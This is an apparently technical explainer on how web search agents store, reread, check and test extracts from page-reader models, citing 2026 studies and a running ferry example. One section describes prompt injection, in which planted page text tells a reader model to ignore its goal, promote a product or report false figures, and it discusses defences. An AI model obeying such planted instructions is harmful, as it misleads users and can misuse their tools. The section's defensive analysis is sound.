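TierMem recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to summarizing. Zhu and colleagues report that it used 54.1% fewer tokens than always using the original text, but this leaves out the 584 tokens the router reads for each question. With those included, as in the table, the saving is 46%. On a second test, LongMemEval, the router recovered just over half of the lost accuracy.

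The pointers probably helped too. Without them, the system had to search all the stored pages whenever the summaries weren't enough, and accuracy on the questions it sent to the original text was 77.5% instead of 81.7%. With about 600 such questions in each version, the difference is close to what chance could produce.

TierMem can also add what it finds in the original text to its summaries. Over three runs of the same questions, the number answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245, and overall accuracy barely changed. Repeating identical questions favours this method, but a browsing agent could still benefit. After rereading the museum's page to find the designer, the tool can add her name to the first extract.

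### A pool of deferred passages

With a pool, a program can bring back a passage without a request from the agent. Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *QRAE*, tested this on search snippets, the short texts that a search returns for each document. Pages that the agent opens aren't affected. If K is the number of results per search, the method works as follows:

1. New snippets join the pool, unless they are duplicates.
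2. If the pool holds at least K snippets, the program picks K of them to score, starting with those it has scored least often.
3. The agent model reads these snippets twice, with and without the query at the end. It doesn't write anything. The program records how much attention a few selected parts of the model, called attention heads, pay to each token.
4. The program scores each snippet and averages the result with any earlier scores for it.
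5. The snippets with the highest averages, half of K rounded up, enter the agent's context and stay there. The rest remain in the pool.

The score measures how widely the query's effect spreads over a snippet. For token u, let Δ(u) be the attention it gains when the query is present, or zero if it gains none. Dividing by the snippet's total gain gives p(u), and for a snippet of n tokens the score is

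score = −Σ p(u) log p(u) / log n

averaged over the selected heads. It is 0 if all the extra attention falls on one token and 1 if it spreads evenly over all of them. A snippet that merely contains "1931" should therefore score lower than one that describes a ferry's launch that year. The program needs access to the model's internal attention values, which commercial services generally don't provide, but a tool could use a reranker to score the pool instead.

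| Agent model | Benchmark | Correct without QRAE | Correct with QRAE | Tokens without QRAE | Tokens with QRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDiver-7B | BrowseComp-Plus | 13.8% | 17.2% | 177,000 | 54,000 |
| DeepDiver-7B | XBench-DeepSearch | 38.0% | 44.0% | 319,000 | 117,000 |
| DeepDiver-7B | FRAMES | 40.9% | 42.8% | 140,000 | 94,000 |
| DeepDiver-7B | SimpleQA | 79.6% | 82.2% | 74,000 | 45,000 |
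| OpenResearcher-30B | BrowseComp-Plus | 53.2% | 53.0% | 1,981,000 | 1,453,000 |
| OpenPangu-2.0-Flash-92B | BrowseComp-Plus | 54.9% | 55.3% | 1,077,000 | 660,000 |

On average, QRAE raised accuracy by 2.35 points and cut token use by about 45% and running time by about 30%. All the clear accuracy gains came from the small 7B agent. For the two stronger agents, QRAE cut token use by 27% and 39% and left accuracy about the same.

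Tan and colleagues also counted the snippets that the program first held back and later added to the context. Runs on BrowseComp-Plus averaged 4.36 of these snippets, of which 1.31 contained marked evidence. Runs on XBench-DeepSearch averaged 11.17, of which 2.69 contained evidence. The average delay was about two steps. The paper doesn't report how much evidence stayed in the pool until the end, so we can't calculate a recovery rate from these counts.

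It is also unclear how much of this evidence became relevant later in the search. In most cases, a useful snippet was held back because other useful snippets from the same search filled the available places. The published algorithm uses one query for the whole search, and the scoring step doesn't take into account what the agent has found in the meantime. New snippets are also scored first. An old snippet may therefore be selected only because a later search returned weaker ones. This corrects for a limit that was too tight, but it might not help with the Maren's designer, whose relevance depends on a name the agent has just learned.

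In a simpler version, the program scored only the current search's results and discarded the rest. DeepDiver then answered 14.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly and used 129,000 tokens, compared with 17.2% and 54,000 tokens for the full method. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but the difference in tokens is large. Tan and colleagues suggest that the agent had to search again for evidence the program had discarded. This version also lacked the permanent list of admitted snippets, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the pool.

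### A workspace the agent can program

Qian and colleagues, whose tracing study found that many supporting passages never reached the agent, responded by letting the agent decide what to do with stored passages. Their Programmatic Search Agent writes short programs that use five operations:

- **Retrieve** finds up to 20 documents for a query.
- **Filter** keeps the documents or passages that meet a condition.
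- **Rerank** orders documents by relevance and keeps up to 10.
- **Extract** picks one passage from each document according to an instruction.
- **Dedupe** removes repeats.

The results remain in a workspace as named variables. Before each step, the agent sees the variables' names, types and sizes, but not their full contents. The last line of each program determines what the agent sees next. If the museum's page is already in the workspace, the agent could look for the designer like this:

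```
page = filter(pool, {"field": "title", "op": "in", "value": ["Five ferries"]})
result = extract(page, "who designed the Maren")
result
```

The program runs no new search, and only the chosen passage enters the context. Extraction still returns one passage per document, but the agent can repeat it with a different instruction. In one recorded run, the agent stored 20 passages about a First World War battle and displayed detailed notes from four. Its next program went back to the other passages and found which force Alexander Godley had commanded.

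The researchers compared this agent with two others. One could only write queries for a fixed sequence of operations. The other had the same five operations and the same workspace, but called the operations as separate tools, so a search followed by reranking and extraction took several steps. These are the percentages of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Agent model | Queries only | Separate tools and workspace | Programs and workspace |
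|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.9 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 44.9 | 47.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 33.4 | 23.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 48.7 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Hunyuan-4-Preview | 57.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| Average | 47.9 | 48.1 | 55.5 |

Programs beat queries alone by 7.56 points on average, and by 4.00 points on a second benchmark, InfoSeek-Eval. The exception is GPT-5.6-Luna on BrowseComp-Plus, which did better with separate tools, but by only four questions out of 830.

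The middle column is the most informative for anyone thinking of adding a store of passages to an existing agent. With the workspace and separate tools, four of the five models gained 2 to 4 points, but Qwen3.8-Flash lost 10. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on combining several operations in one step. With DeepSeek, the programs made 31 retrieval requests per question, compared with 44 for queries alone, so more searching doesn't explain their better results.

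Writing programs helps only when the agent has enough steps. In a test with Qwen3.8-Flash on 128 questions, the programming agent scored 35% with a limit of 10 steps, compared with 39% for the query-only agent. With limits of 30 to 50 steps, the programming agent led by about 12 to 13 points.

Another test with 128 questions examined whether hiding stored text from the agent does harm. One version of a GLM-5.3-Flash agent saw only what its program had selected, and the other also saw every passage extracted in that step. The first version received 37% less text and answered five more questions correctly, though that difference could be due to chance. There was no sign that showing the agent less text did harm.

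### When going back doesn't help

Yao and colleagues' main experiments showed how badly condensed text can serve later questions. They also tested whether an agent could fetch deleted text when it needed it. They used the recorded shop conversations from τ-bench and kept a quarter of the tokens. For each deleted piece, the program left either a short gist or a marker that something was missing. The model then estimated the probability that the remaining text contained what a later question needed. If this was below 50%, the program restored deleted pieces, starting with those whose gist or marker shared the most words with the question. It could restore at most a quarter of the original tokens.

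With gists, accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 88.8% when the model was given the full text. Using gists also took 2.0% more tokens, because the program reread the text for 73% of the questions.

The main failure was choosing the wrong pieces to restore. Raising the threshold to 70% led to more rereading but added only 0.6 points. A question about an order number may share few words with the record that contains it, and a short gist has even fewer words to match. Plain markers scored 72.6%, slightly better than gists. A page tool can avoid word matching by sending the whole stored page and the new question to a reader model, so this result is stronger evidence against word matching than against rereading.

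Rereading also fails if the model misunderstood the page the first time. SCORE, the agent in *Navigating Sparse Evidence*, takes notes on images of slides, links each note to its image, and reloads those images before it answers. The paper raises the concern that the agent might reject a page before it knows enough to judge it. For example, a question might ask about a company's results in 2014 but identify the company only by its rank in 2010. If the agent sees the 2014 page first, it can't yet know that it needs that page.

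The developers therefore let the agent reopen rejected pages at the end of the search. The share of questions for which it had every needed page rose from 78.4% to 78.5%, and accuracy fell from 77.16% to 76.79%, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent had already kept nearly all the needed pages it found, so there was little to recover. The developers inspected the pages it had wrongly rejected and found that it had misread them and would probably do so again. They note that rereading could be more useful in longer searches.

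A page tool should therefore change something on the second reading. If the reader model took the Maren's tonnage from the wrong row, repeating the same request may well produce the same mistake. The agent has a better chance of catching it with a stronger reader, a more specific goal or the original table.

### Noticing that something is missing

Fetching a page again, caching it and keeping pointers to it all depend on the agent suspecting that something is missing. An agent that sees "780*" has a reason to look for a footnote, but "780 gross tons" looks complete. Devoto and colleagues' agents, for example, seldom retrieved the text they had archived.

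Models can detect some gaps if a program prompts them to check. TierMem's trained router caught 71.7% of the cases in which the summaries weren't enough but the original text was. Before training, it caught 44.7%. Zhu and colleagues found that it often accepted a summary for mentioning the right subject, even though the exact detail was missing. A web agent could make the same mistake with an extract about the Maren that doesn't name the designer.

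In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the value of such a check differed between datasets. On MultiRC, they simulated rereading the full text for the quarter of later questions that the model rated least answerable. This raised accuracy from 67% to 74%, but rereading for a random quarter raised it to 73%, because nearly all of the questions had lost some evidence and almost any choice helped. On FEVER, the check was much more useful, raising accuracy from 71% to 86%, compared with 77% for a random quarter.

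A tool can also search every stored page for each new name the agent finds and report the number of matches, without waiting for the agent to request a search. After the agent identifies the Maren, it might see "Maren: 14 further mentions on the museum's page, 3 in the shipping register". This report takes about 20 tokens, requires no model call, and shows the agent where to look for the designer.

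Before the agent gives its final answer, the tool could also send each stored page to the reader model with the user's full question and the proposed answer, and ask for anything that supports, contradicts or qualifies that answer. For 20 pages the size of the museum's, the input would cost about 18 cents at Gemini 3.8 Flash's price. The reader would have a good chance of finding the footnote about the Maren's tonnage, even if the agent had never seen the asterisk.

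## Checking and testing a page reader

A wrong figure in an extract can be as hard for the agent to notice as a missing one. If the reader model copies the ferry Maren's tonnage as 870 instead of 780, the figure is still plausible and the agent has no page to compare it with. Finding the error requires checking the extract against the page. A program can do some of this checking during the search, and a tester can do more in advance.

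### How far agents trust a report

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle false reports. The researchers asked 14 models to summarize three documents at a time from a set of 45 research papers and novels. For each document, the agent could call a second model, which returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. In the main test, one main claim in each summary was false. For example, the summary of a famous paper on language models named the wrong basic technique.

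The agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases (95% interval 31.9 to 48.5). Individual models ranged from 22.5% to 61.4%. The pooled rate was 24.0% for older, well-known papers and 55.4% for papers that appeared after the models' training. A browsing agent mostly looks up things it doesn't know, so the higher figure is probably the better estimate for one.

In a further test, seven models answered 60 multiple-choice questions about long documents, using reports of eight to ten sentences. When one decisive sentence in the report supported a wrong option, the models chose that option 94.7% of the time. With correct reports, they answered 99.2% correctly. The models couldn't open the documents, and without a report they scored only 40.3%. The 94.7% therefore reflects how much they depended on the report as much as how easily they believed it.

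Yang and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the agent's prompt in the summarizing task. These are averages for six of the models:

| Added instruction | Accuracy with correct summaries | False claims repeated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 39.0% |
| Verify conflicting information with more tool calls | 69.9% | 35.2% |
| Compare the summary with what you already know | 63.7% | 29.3% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 66.4% | 38.0% |

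Asking the agents to verify helped a little on average and didn't reduce accuracy when the summaries were correct. Two models repeated 15 to 19 points fewer false claims, but the other four changed little or got worse. Verification had little chance to work because a repeated call returned the same false summary. An agent that can open the stored page might gain more from verifying.

### How often readers make mistakes

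Yang and colleagues planted the errors, so their figures measure trust, not how often a reader model makes mistakes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured error rates in three open-source research systems by comparing what each model wrote with what it had received.

| Output | System | Samples | With a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of one document | MS-Agent | 110 | 0.9% |
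| Summary of one document | TrajectoryKit | 154 | 14.9% |
| Snippet copied from one document | AI-Q | 189 | 3.8% |
| Snippet copied from one document | MS-Agent | 110 | 6.4% |
| Summary of all results for a query | AI-Q | 192 | 62.0% |

Of the two systems that summarize single documents, MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano as its reader and TrajectoryKit uses the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Hirsch and colleagues attribute the gap between the systems' error rates, 14.9% and 0.9% of sentences, to the models. If mistakes are independent, at the 14.9% rate 55% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one. The 0.9% rate comes from one mistake in 110 sentences, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

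For summaries, mistakes also include missing or incomplete citations, so the rate of false statements is lower than the mistake rate in the table. In TrajectoryKit, though, most mistakes were statements that the source didn't support. A snippet counted as a mistake if it had lost context it needed, as when a table row appears without its headings.

GPT-5 mini did the judging. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, it agreed with their choice among six labels 76% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little. Because the study covered only running text, it provides no error rate for tables, where a reader model can easily take a figure from the wrong row.

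Whole agents make more mistakes than a good single-page reader. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that between 9.8% and 15.1% of the claims made by six research agents had no support in anything the agents had retrieved. They tested the agents on 100 tasks chosen because those tasks tended to provoke such errors, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

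A reader's early mistake can also shape the rest of a search, and more searching doesn't necessarily correct it. *IterSynth* (2026) describes failed runs in which an agent wrote a false claim from an authoritative-looking source into its running summary. In later rounds, the agent tended to look for evidence that agreed with the claim.

### Checks while the agent is running

The program behind the page tool has both the page and the extract, so it can compare them before the agent sees anything. The simplest check is whether each quotation in the evidence occurs on the page. *TRACER* (2026), a system for agents with several tools, requires every source quotation to match the tool's output character for character.

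Checking quotations by exact match raises many false alarms. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judged written answers and quoted the passage behind each verdict. An exact search found 62.3% of the 1,343 quotations. Another 288 were in the answers, but the judge had left out their Markdown symbols, and 133 more were shortened or reordered. Only 85, about 6%, weren't in the answers at all. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects facts about plants and animals, found 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations word for word. Some of the misses came from the way its database stored quotation marks. Reader prompts can add to the problem; for example, the one in *Search More, Think Less* allows "minimally edited passages".

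When a program searches a page for the reader's quotation, it should ignore differences in spacing, quotation marks and Markdown symbols. It should ignore them only while searching, because the asterisk in a figure such as "780*" looks like Markdown but points to a footnote. Once the program finds the passage, it can return the page's own text instead of the reader's copy, which also restores any asterisk the reader dropped.

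Approximate matching needs more care. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which assesses how original research papers are, compares a quotation with its source using the ratio

similarity = 2M/T

where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both texts. It accepts quotations with a confidence score above 0.6. Suppose a reader copies the Maren's row as "Maren, Tolvik Yard, 1931, 870". Four of the five words match, so the ratio is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8, and a threshold of 0.6 on this ratio would let the wrong tonnage through. Numbers need an exact match even if the words around them don't.

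The program can also check that every number in the summary appears on the page. It should treat 1,240 and 1240 as the same, but it will still flag totals and conversions that the reader calculated correctly. TRACER offers a way to handle these by requiring its model to label each sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference, and to quote the figures behind each inference.

A number check can't catch a figure from the wrong row. If the summary gives the Maren's tonnage as 905, which is the Sandpiper's, the summary passes because 905 is on the page. The check might also miss many of the false claims in Yang and colleagues' main test, since each of those had to change more than a number.

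Even an exact quotation may not support the summary. To test this, a program can send only the evidence and the goal to a model and compare its answer with the summary. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) uses the same principle, that good evidence should be enough to reproduce the answer. For an extract of 1,500 tokens, the extra call processes an eighth as much text as another pass over the museum's page. The test should catch a summary that gives 905 when the evidence contains the Maren's row. It won't reveal a missing footnote, because evidence containing "780" still reproduces the answer "780".

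The reader's prompt can prevent some errors. A reader model may use its own knowledge to correct or add to a page, although the agent needs the page's actual content. A prompt in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) instructs the model to report only what is in the document, without adding knowledge or judging whether a claim is true.

The tool also has to distinguish "not found" from "not read". Dai and colleagues' prompt warns the reader model that the page "may be truncated", but the reply is plain text without a field for this, so the program has to add the notice of a cut itself. With all of these checks, a result might look like this:

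```
{
  "result": "found",
  "evidence": "Maren | Tolvik Yard | 1931 | 780*",
  "evidence_on_page": true,
  "summary": "The Maren measured 870 gross tons.",
  "numbers_not_on_page": ["870"],
  "characters_read": 20000,
  "characters_on_page": 48000
}
```

The result shows that the summary has a wrong number and that the footnote may be in the 28,000 characters the model didn't read.

But a warning alone may not be enough. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with web search, agents received false results labelled as having low reliability and were told to consider the label. They still repeated 70.3% of the false answers, compared with 75.4% without the labels or the instruction. When a check fails, it is safer for the program to withhold the summary and return only the evidence, or to run the reader again. OpenNovelty similarly downgrades any judgment that has no verified quotation, and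 does so automatically.

### Instructions planted on a page

Anyone who can add text to a page, even by leaving a comment, can include instructions for the reader model. These might be to ignore its goal, recommend a product or report a false figure, and they may be invisible to human visitors. The model receives the tool's instructions and the page as one text, and it can mistake the planted instructions for the tool's.

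Separating the reader from the agent limits the damage. A reader call without tools can't send a message, buy anything or open another address. If it receives only the page and the goal, it also has very little private information to reveal. A second call to the agent model gives the same protection if the program leaves out the agent's history and tools. A reader that can search and click links, like the one in WebThinker, has less protection.

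The separation doesn't prevent a false report. If planted text leads the reader to report that somebody other than Ingrid Dahl designed the Maren, the agent receives an ordinary-looking extract, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the agent will often accept it. Checking quotations against the page doesn't catch the error, because the planted sentence is on the page. Verbatim evidence can also carry a planted instruction to an agent that does have tools.

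A page tool can remove text that is invisible on the rendered page and mark evidence as quoted material that the agent must not obey. Neither measure is reliable enough for an agent that can spend money or send private files. Those actions need a safeguard outside the models, such as asking the user to confirm them. The agent can also check important facts against a second source that is unlikely to be controlled by the same person as the first.

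### A test procedure

Run-time checks can find statements that the page doesn't support, but they can't show what an extract has left out. For that, someone has to decide in advance what each page contains that matters. Yao and colleagues' experiments are a good model, and a tester can adapt them to page readers:

1. Store a fixed set of pages, so that every reader receives the same input. BrowseComp-Plus provides one, but a tool for a particular subject needs pages from that subject.
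2. Write a current question and a later question for each page. The reader receives only the current one, as its goal. Some of the later questions should need the same passages as the current question, and others should need different ones.
3. Mark the passages that each answer requires, including column headings, footnotes and caveats.
4. Run the reader, then prepare three other versions of each page: the full text, a random selection of its sentences with as many tokens as the extract, and no text at all.
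5. Count the marked passages in each version. If the reader paraphrases, a person or a judge model has to decide whether a passage's content arrived.
6. Give every version to the same agent model and have it answer both questions.
7. Check a sample of the extracts' sentences against the full pages for false statements.
8. Add up the tokens that the reader and the agent used.

The version without text shows how many questions the model can answer by guessing or from memory. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, which used four-choice questions about long conversations, a model scored 81.4% without reading the conversations. Harder answer choices lowered the score to about 60%.

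The extract also has to beat random deletion, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments, however respectable its recall looks.

Every version should answer the same questions so that results can be compared question by question. Answers about the same page tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the confidence intervals from ordinary formulas too narrow. Yao and colleagues avoided this by resampling whole texts. For ten of their analyses, they also wrote down 51 predictions and decision rules before sending any requests to a model, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as the expected one. Of the 51, 36 held fully.

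Measuring how often a page reader makes false statements takes a large sample. If a tester checks n independent sentences and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The tester would have to check 300 sentences without finding an error to conclude that the rate is probably below 1%.

Complete searches are worth running only after these tests, because their scores also depend on the agent. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) placed the decisive passages in two agents' contexts, with and without a hint. The agent using Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 23 of 25 runs without the hint and 21 of 25 with it. The agent using Nemotron answered correctly in only 12 and 9 of 26, although the same model had scored 89% with the same passages in a simpler test. In 19 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds. Even a perfect page reader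 would have scored poorly with that agent. The scoring program also rejected some answers because of their bold formatting, and removing the bold markers raised Nemotron's results to 14 and 11.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 pages, each with three passages that support the current question and three others that support the later one, for a total of 600 of each kind. The extracts and the random selections both keep a quarter of each page's tokens. The percentages are delivery recall, the share of available supporting passages that reach the agent.

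| Question | Supporting passages | In the extracts | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 600 | 510 (85%) | 150 (25%) |
| Later | 600 | 168 (28%) | 150 (25%) |
| Both | 1,200 | 678 (56.5%) | 300 (25%) |

The reader does very well on current questions. On later ones it delivers only 18 more passages (3 percentage points) than random deletion. The 95% margin of error for this difference is about 5 points if the passages are independent, so it could be due to chance. The combined figure of 56.5% does not show the gap between current and later questions.

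A final-answer score could also hide this loss. If each passage contains one fact, and the agent recovers 70% of the 432 missing later facts from other pages or its training, it ends up with about 168 + 302 = 470 of the 600 facts, or 78%. Someone who saw only a score near 78% might conclude that the extracts serve later questions fairly well, though they contained only 28% of the evidence. The score also wouldn't reflect the extra searches. If the museum's page were the only source for the Maren's designer, the agent couldn't make up for the loss.

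Counting only the agent's tokens can be just as misleading. A 1,500-token extract cuts the agent's input from the museum's page by 87.5%, but this figure excludes the 12,000 tokens that the reader model processes.

Published savings often count only part of the total token use. Qian and colleagues report average reductions of 28.3% and 33.9% on their two benchmarks, but these count only the tokens in the agent's last call. Yao and colleagues included the tokens used to select sentences. On three of their collections, condensing a text saved input tokens only after about 7 to 11 later questions, with one request per question.

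### Graders that read summaries

A test can have the same weakness as the tool it tests. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluate research agents partly by checking their reports' claims against the cited web pages. To save money, they first have GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, summarize each cited page. GPT-4.1-mini then uses the summary to label the claim as supported, contradicted or insufficiently supported.

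If a report correctly names Ingrid Dahl as the Maren's designer and cites the museum's page, but the summary of that page leaves her out, the grader will probably mark the claim as insufficiently supported. If another report gives the tonnage as exactly 780 and the summary omits the footnote, the grader will probably accept a claim that is too certain.

One of the tested agents, LangChain's Open Deep Research, also uses GPT-4.1-nano to summarize pages. If the model omits the same caveats in both roles, the grader will miss this agent's errors more often than other agents'. Open Deep Research had the highest share of supported citations on two of the three question sets, but the results don't show whether the shared summarizer contributed. The paper reports at least 95% agreement in a human check, but that check was of a different judge, which scores how fully a report covers its subject.

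Graders can work from the original pages instead. Hirsch and colleagues take them from the system's log, because fetching a page again might hit a paywall or return different content. Their judge has to copy out the supporting passages, and a program rejects any that don't occur word for word in the source. Zhan and colleagues keep the cost down by retrieving only the parts of the sources closest to each claim. A small model first checks the claim against those parts, and a larger one handles the cases that remain. The checker scored 95.2% accuracy on FEVER and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. Retrieval can still miss a distant footnote, so claims about exact figures are worth checking against the whole page.
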